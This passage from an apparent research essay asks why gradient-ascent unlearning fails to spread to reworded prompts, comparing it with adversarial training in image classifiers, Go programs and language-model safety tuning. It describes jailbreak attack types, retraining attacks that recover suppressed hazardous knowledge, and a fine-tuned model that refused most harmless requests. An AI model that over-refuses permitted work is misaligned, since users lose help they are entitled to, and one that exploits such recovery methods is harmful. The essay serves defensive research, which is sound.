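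A stronger version of the explanation is that training should continue after the listed form is suppressed. Under the smallest-change argument, this could help, but plain GA can rarely continue that long without damaging what the model should retain. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* reports that the loss on retained text exploded within tens of steps. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, longer training reduced recall of unlisted facts about the same authors, but it reduced recall of facts about everyone else just as much.

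### Is each wording stored separately?

Forgetting would also fail to spread if the model kept a separate copy of a fact for each wording. Separate copies would be one reason for low gradient overlap, so this explanation partly supports the smallest-change argument. But unlike that argument, it implies that GA on one wording could leave the other copies untouched however long it ran.

Experiments on learning are evidence against the idea that models store a fully separate copy of a fact for each wording, because facts learned in one form were also available in forms the models had never trained on. Wu and colleagues trained models on one description of each family fact, and the models gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.39 to 0.47 in unseen paraphrases. Skow and colleagues found that teaching facts in one language raised the answers' likelihood by 0.82 in that language and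 by 0.47 when the question was in another.

Separate copies should also make a fact harder to remove if the model learned it from several descriptions. But in 9 of 12 comparisons, GA's paraphrase scores were higher for facts learned from three descriptions than for facts learned from one.

Comparisons of hidden states support the same conclusion, but less strongly, because high cosine similarities are weak evidence in Qwen models. Xiang and colleagues found that the hidden states for an English question and its translation were similar through most of one Qwen model and diverged only in late layers.

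A milder version of the explanation fits the evidence better. A model could store a fact in a way that serves many wordings and also memorise the sentence it learned the fact from. GA on that sentence could then disrupt the memorised wording more than the stored fact. This would explain why unlearning from a new description worked better on paraphrases of the family facts than unlearning from the training text.

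### Is the objective enough on its own?

The simplest rival explanation uses only the first premise of the smallest-change argument, that the GA objective doesn't include other wordings. They may therefore survive whether training ends near the starting weights or far from them. Adding paraphrases to the objective can help under either explanation, so that benefit doesn't distinguish the two.

The objective alone can't explain which wordings the model forgets, because that also depends on earlier training, as Yu and colleagues and Wu and colleagues found. The explanation must also include some property of the starting weights, and gradient overlap is a natural candidate. But overlap affects any training that follows the gradient, whether or not it ends at the smallest change that works.

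To separate the explanations, we need to know whether a larger weight change broadens forgetting under the same objective. The evidence conflicts. In experiments by Meng and colleagues, fine-tuning edits carried over to paraphrases much less when each weight's change was small. This favours the smallest-change argument, but the edits replaced facts instead of suppressing them. In the Harry Potter experiments by Zhang and colleagues, higher learning rates mostly failed to make the models forget more of the books' content, which favours the objective-only explanation.

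A cleaner experiment would unlearn the same sentences several times, each time with a different penalty on how far the weights move from their starting values, and stop each run when the sentences reached the same low probability. If the models that had moved farther also forgot more paraphrases, without forgetting more of the facts they were meant to keep, then distance would matter as the smallest-change argument says. If the models remembered paraphrases equally well at every distance, the objective and the starting weights would be enough to explain why forgetting follows the wording.

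## Does adversarial training produce the same kind of local patch?

Adversarial training teaches a model to resist inputs designed to make it fail. Like gradient ascent (GA), it sometimes fixes only the cases used in training. But it can also protect a model against a much wider range of inputs, and in one well-understood setting it does so with a small weight change. The narrow fixes have several causes, and none of the studies below traces them to a preference for small changes.

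### Training against the worst case

Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which can give wrong answers after changes to an image that are too slight for people to notice. Adversarial training minimises

the sum over training images of max loss(x + δ, y; θ), where the maximum is over all δ in Δ.

Here x is an image, y its correct label, θ the weights, δ a change to the image, and Δ the set of allowed changes. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) uses a typical Δ, in which each pixel can change by up to a limit ε. Each training step searches for the allowed change that raises the loss most, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed image.

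GA trains on a fixed list of texts, while adversarial training searches for new cases as the weights change, so it can find a weakness that a fix has merely moved to another allowed input. The loss in adversarial training also has a target, the correct label, so the weight updates shrink once the model is right. And each image constrains the model's behaviour on a whole neighbourhood of inputs, whereas each text in GA's list constrains it on only one input. To unlearn Stephen King's year of birth in the same way, a developer would have to search at every step for a prompt that still produces "1947" and train on that.

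In a linear model, checking the worst allowed change to an input is enough to check the whole neighbourhood. Suppose the score is 3x₁ − x₂, a positive score is correct, and the input is (1, 1), which scores 2. If each number can change by up to 0.4, the worst change is (−0.4, +0.4), which lowers the score by 0.4 × (3 + 1) = 1.6. The score is still 0.4, so no allowed change can make it negative. In a neural network, the slope varies within the neighbourhood, so a search for the worst change can miss it.

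If we treat each training case as a constraint, as in the overlap calculations for unlearning, adversarial training is likely to produce a local patch when the training cases resemble one another but not the test inputs. A patch is unlikely when the search keeps finding varied failures, because a narrow change probably wouldn't fix them all.

### Robust to one kind of change

The clearest examples of narrow fixes come from early work on small image classifiers. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) trained a classifier to resist slight changes to every pixel, using CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. It classified 71.0 percent of the test images correctly under such changes. Accuracy fell to 16.4 percent when the attacker could choose, for each image, between these changes and a second kind, which can alter a few pixels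 a lot but limits the total change. It fell to 8.7 percent when the second option was instead a small rotation and shift of the image.

Tramèr and Boneh prove with a simple example that some of this failure is unavoidable. Each input has one strong feature, which usually equals the label (+1 or −1), and, say, 10,000 weak features, which are very noisy but whose averages are each shifted by 0.02 towards the label.

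| Attack | Effect on the strong feature | Effect on the expected sum of the weak features |
|---|---|---|
| Change every feature by up to 0.04 | 1 becomes 0.96 | 200 becomes −200 |
| Change the features by 2 in total | 1 becomes −1 | 200 becomes 198 |

A classifier that relies on the strong feature resists the first attack but not the second, and one that relies on the weak features does the reverse. For this kind of data, every classifier's error averages at least 50 percent across the two attacks, no better than always giving the same answer. A preference for small weight changes can't explain this error, because no setting of the weights would bring it below 50 percent.

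On real photographs, though, most of the failure was avoidable. Tramèr and Boneh trained another classifier on whichever of the two pixel changes was worse for each image, and it classified 61.1 percent correctly when the attacker could choose between them. The best classifiers for each kind of change scored 71.0 and 66.2 percent against that kind alone, so a single classifier facing both could have reached at most 66.2. The trade-off therefore lowered accuracy by about 5 points. Most of the gap between the first classifier's 16.4 percent and the new one's 61.1 arose because the first classifier's training objective left out the second kind of change.

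Even after training on both pixel changes and rotations, a classifier scored 65.7 percent when the attacker had to choose one, but 56.0 percent when the attacker could mix weaker versions of both. The classifiers trained on two kinds of change also reached 100 percent accuracy on their training images, far above their accuracy on new ones. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that these classifiers may have memorised more because they could not find features that resist both attacks.

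One of these fixes was near the network's input, although the smallest-change argument would put it near the output. For images of handwritten digits, training against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel produced first-layer filters that subtract a threshold from each pixel and set negative results to zero. Most pixels in these images are zero, and the filters remove the effect of raising one of them to 0.3, but not to 0.5. The classifier scored 91.4 percent against the kind of change it had trained on, and 6.8 percent when the attacker could choose among three kinds.

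### Overfitting to a single-step search

A fix can also fail within the set of changes it was meant to cover. The fast gradient sign method, the search that needs the least computation, computes the loss gradient with respect to the pixels once and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. This finds the exact worst change if the loss is linear over the neighbourhood. Stronger searches take several small steps and recompute the gradient after each one.

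Wong and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with different searches, then tested them all with a strong multi-step attack using the same ε.

| Search during training | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| One step from the original image | 85.2 | 0.0 |
| One step from a random nearby point | 85.3 | 44.0 |
| The same, with a step twice as large as ε | 86.1 | 0.0 |
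| Seven small steps | 82.5 | 50.7 |

They call the failure catastrophic overfitting, because accuracy under the stronger attack drops to zero suddenly, even on the training images.

This can happen when the score curves. Suppose the correct class scores 1 at the original image and slightly more just to the right of it. A single-step search then moves left, to the edge of the allowed range. If the score there is also 1, the search finds no error, even if the score at the right edge is −1.

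Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, observed the change during training. Around epoch 23, accuracy under a multi-step attack fell from 40.1 percent to zero, while accuracy under the single-step attack rose from 43.5 to 86.7 percent. They also measured the cosine between the pixel gradients at an image and at a random point nearby. (Gradient overlap compares weight gradients instead.) The cosine fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch, so the loss was no longer close to linear and a single step no longer pointed towards the worst change to the image.

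Adversarial training worked when the search found inputs on which the model really failed, whether or not training included smaller changes. A single step from the original image moves every pixel by exactly ε, so training never includes smaller changes, and Wong and colleagues suggested this as a reason for the failure. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested the idea by running a multi-step search but pushing its results out to the same extreme changes. The classifier scored 50.6 percent under attack, against 50.5 percent with the ordinary multi-step search.

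In a very small network, Andriushchenko and Flammarion could identify the patch. The network had one layer with four filters, and after the collapse one had become an edge detector that amplified slight noise. Setting that filter to zero raised the cosine from 0.08 to 0.71, about its value before the collapse. The patch was local in weights, but it was not a small change, because the filter and its outgoing weights had grown far more than the others. In deep networks, they could not find particular filters that caused the collapse.

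The order of events also counts against the smallest-change argument as an explanation here. Training first made the network moderately but genuinely robust, then replaced this more general solution with the patch because the patch did much better on the single-step objective.

### Known attacks in Go

Adversarial training on a fixed collection of known failures is closer to GA, because nobody searches for new cases at each step. An example is KataGo, a program that plays Go far better than people do. In 2022, researchers found that an opponent could beat it by building cyclic groups of stones. From December of that year, KataGo's developers started 0.08 percent of its self-play training games from hand-written positions based on this strategy. They added more as players found other cyclic arrangements, until such games made up a few tenths of a percent.

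Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, trained new opponents against the strongest KataGo network from the end of 2023. One won 91 percent of its games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move. It repeatedly induced KataGo to give away two stones, rather than using cyclic groups. This strategy worked less well than cyclic attacks when KataGo searched more positions.

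The new strategy may exploit an unrelated flaw that training on cyclic positions wouldn't be expected to remove, so it is weak evidence that the training fixed only the cyclic weakness. In unlearning terms, using it is closer to asking about a different fact than to rewording the same question. The developers had to keep adding cyclic arrangements, which is better evidence of a narrow fix, though it doesn't show how well the network handled those arrangements beforehand.

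### Safety training in language models

Safety fine-tuning of language models normally uses a fixed set of prompts, so it also resembles GA more than worst-case training. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) uses artificial data to study how safe and unsafe inputs form separate clusters in a model's activations, and which weight changes separate them. Ren and colleagues' survey describes similar clusters for forgotten and retained questions in GA-unlearned models. In both cases, the model can treat one group of inputs differently while keeping what it knows, so the change is local to that group.

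Latent adversarial training, a more direct application, searches for harmful changes to a model's hidden states instead of its input text. One change to a hidden state can represent many different wordings, so the protection might extend further. But in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) list it among defences that have not consistently withstood retraining on forgotten material, which is a harder test than rewording a prompt because the attacker can change the weights.

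Some recent methods restrict which weights can change. *NeuroBreak* (2025) describes safety training that updates only selected neurons. Such a fix is local in weights by design, so it provides no evidence about which weights unrestricted training would change.

A small intervention can still protect against many kinds of attack. In *AttentionSwitch*, Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026) left a model's weights unchanged and trained roughly ten thousand extra numbers that strengthen or weaken the output of selected attention heads (the parallel units inside each attention part). They trained on 30 or 120 prompts, half of which were harmful and covered three types of attack. They then tested the defence on nine types, six of them absent from training. The table shows the results for four older open models.

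| Model | Harmful prompts refused: no defence | After training on 30 prompts | After training on 120 prompts | Harmless requests answered: no defence | After training on 120 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 87.5% | 99.6% | 99.4% | 99.4% | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek | 61.7% | 92.1% | 98.5% | 99.0% | 96.4% |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 43.2% | 91.6% | 97.4% | 99.4% | 97.0% |
| Vicuna | 77.8% | 99.8% | 100.0% | 97.8% | 93.6% |

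The averages include the three types used in training, but those can't account for the whole improvement. Even if OpenChat refused every prompt of those types after training on 30 prompts, it must also have refused at least 87 percent of the prompts from unseen types, assuming each type supplied the same number of test prompts.

The likely reason, on the constraint picture, is that all the attacks contain a harmful request and call for the same response, so their gradients may share a direction that a few examples are enough to reveal. Some unseen attacks may also resemble a training attack, since Obidov and colleagues describe several that use similar methods to find their wording. They did not measure gradient overlap. Their training also used fixed prompts, so the result is weak evidence of how well the defended model would resist an attacker who searches it for weaknesses.

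Larger changes were not better. When the team fine-tuned all of Llama-3.1's weights on the same 30 prompts, the model refused 98.7 percent of harmful prompts but answered only 4.4 percent of harmless ones. This excessive refusal resembles the way plain GA can spread forgetting to material that the model should retain. With the team's own method, refusals of harmful prompts peaked when it adjusted about 20 to 30 percent of the heads and declined when it adjusted more.

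### Small changes with a general effect

A theorem in *Feature Purification* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) is the strongest counterexample to the idea that small changes must be narrow. The paper studies two-layer networks in which every input combines a few active features out of a very large number. Ordinary training gives each successful neuron a large weight on one useful feature and a tiny weight on each of the others. Allen-Zhu and Li call these tiny weights a dense mixture.

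Suppose a neuron has a weight of 1 on its own feature and 0.002 on each of 10,000 others. An ordinary input has 25 active features of size 0.2, so its length is 1. The dense mixture of small weights adds at most 25 × 0.2 × 0.002 = 0.01 to the neuron's response, which is negligible. An attacker can add 0.005 to every feature. This change has a length of 0.5, but it adds 10,000 × 0.005 × 0.002 = 0.1 to the response, ten times as much.

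The dense mixture barely affects ordinary inputs, so ordinary training does little to remove it. Adversarial training produces inputs on which the mixture matters. In the example, removing it changes the neuron's weights by 0.2, about a fifth of their length, and leaves the useful weight unchanged.

Allen-Zhu and Li prove that adversarial training makes this kind of correction when it starts from a normally trained network. As the number of features grows, the squared weight change shrinks toward zero as a share of the squared weights. If training uses a suitable single-step search, the network then resists almost every change to an input within the Euclidean distance used in training, however the attacker finds it. By "local" they mean only that the weights stay close to their starting values. The correction is spread across the neurons, and its effect isn't limited to the training inputs.

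Their experiments on CIFAR-10 are less clear about the size of the change. Adversarial training that started from a normally trained 34-layer network raised accuracy under one attack from zero to 42.2 percent, while accuracy on ordinary images fell from 93.9 to 65.5 percent. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest, as a guide, that the cosine between each neuron's weights before and after is about 0.8 or more. But two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.8 differ by 63 percent of that length, whereas GA moved the 1B Llama model by roughly 0.1 percent of the length of its weight vector. The theorem shows that a small change can be general, but these experiments don't show a general change as small as those in unlearning.

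Allen-Zhu and Li also prove that, on similar data, a linearised version of the network gets about half of the inputs wrong under attack, whatever method trains it, because it can't switch off weak signals as the full network can. A linear approximation can therefore miss a general solution that the real network can reach. This result does not refute the overlap formula for unlearning, because they linearise around random weights, while the formula linearises around trained ones.

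Faghri (2022) proves in *Training Efficiency and Robustness in Deep Learning* that the smallest solution for a linear classifier is the most robust one. The distance from an input to the point where the classifier changes its answer is the size of the score divided by the length of the weights. If every training example must score at least 1 for the correct class, the shortest weights therefore keep the closest example as far as possible from that point.

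For example, take a classifier that must give the input (1, 2) a score of at least 1. The weights (0.2, 0.4) do this and have length 0.45, and an attacker has to move the input by 2.24 to change the answer. The weights (1, 0) also give a score of 1, but they have length 1, and a move of 1 is enough to change the answer. The choice of norm matters here too, because short weights in one norm protect against input changes measured in a matching norm. "Smallest" here means closest to zero, not closest to an earlier model, so the result applies to unlearning only by analogy. Still, it shows that the smallest solution is not always a patch.

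### Separate suppressors for separate data

In a middle case between a single patch and a general change, training builds several suppressors that each cover part of the data. Qian and colleagues designed Layered Unlearning to produce this. They suspect that standard unlearning adds one shared mechanism that suppresses the whole forget set, so that retraining on any part of the set disables that mechanism and brings back the rest. Their method divides the forget set into parts and unlearns them in stages.

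| Stage | Texts to unlearn | Texts to retain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B, C and the usual retain set |
| 2 | A and B | C and the usual retain set |
| 3 | A, B and C | The usual retain set |

In the first stage, the model has to suppress A without affecting B or C, so the change must lie in directions that distinguish A from B and C, as in the earlier calculation with a retained prompt. Later stages can add suppressors that cover more of the data. If an attacker then retrains the model on C, the last suppressor may fail, but the one that covers only A should survive.

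Qian and colleagues first tried this on a simple classification task with two parts, A and B. Retraining on B raised accuracy on A from 0.02 to 0.93 after standard unlearning, but only to 0.30 after layered unlearning. Retraining on A restored B almost completely with either method, so the protection worked in only one direction.

They then used the 7-billion-weight Zephyr model and multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. The next table shows accuracy on part A after retraining on part C. Guessing would score about 0.25. RMU scrambles hidden states, and SimNPO is related to gradient ascent (GA).

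| Unlearning method | Retrained on | Standard | Layered |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | Questions | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| RMU | Documents | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| SimNPO | Questions | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| SimNPO | Documents | 0.55 | 0.47 |

Layered unlearning gave substantial protection against retraining on questions but weaker protection against retraining on ordinary documents. With RMU, however, retraining on the questions in A brought back slightly more of C after layered unlearning (0.50) than after standard unlearning (0.45). So layered unlearning made some of the knowledge harder to recover but did not erase it.

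Qian and colleagues also looked for the parts of a one-layer transformer, trained on an artificial language, that resisted retraining. They moved components from a layered model into a standard one, retrained it on B and tested it on A. Accuracy returned to 0.75 without a swap, and to 0.73 when they swapped the embedding and unembedding matrices, so the protection was not in the output matrix. Swapping the attention weights limited accuracy to 0.52. Yang and colleagues likewise found much of the new suppression of forgotten answers in attention.

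The last stage of layered unlearning uses the same forget and retain sets as standard unlearning, but the resulting model behaves differently under retraining. So the kind of suppressor that training builds depends on the weights at the start of that stage as well as the objective. Qian and colleagues did not set out to test whether the layered model had moved farther, so distance may or may not help explain the difference. Their method also takes more computation, needs careful tuning at every stage, and becomes harder to use as the number of parts grows.

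### A similar outcome with different causes

The analogy with adversarial training supports the first premise of the smallest-change argument much better than the others. On CIFAR-10, models became resistant to the second kind of pixel change once the training objective included it. We would expect this if narrow fixes come from what the objective leaves out, and explaining it requires no assumption about distance.

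None of these studies compared equally robust models at different distances from their original weights, so none can show that small changes cause narrow fixes. The evidence they do give about size is mixed, since the patch in the four-filter network involved unusually large weights, while feature purification was small and general.

Adversarial training suggests that unlearning should search for prompts that still reveal the fact, and should give the model a target, such as a spread of plausible years, instead of an unlimited push away from the right one. The search is harder. For images, researchers can define the allowed changes in a line of mathematics, and the correct label stays the same for all of them, but nobody has a comparable definition of all the prompts that depend on a fact. A search over paraphrases of "Stephen King was born in" could miss a question about whether he was alive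 for the moon landing, and training against the paraphrases would then produce a wider patch that is still local.
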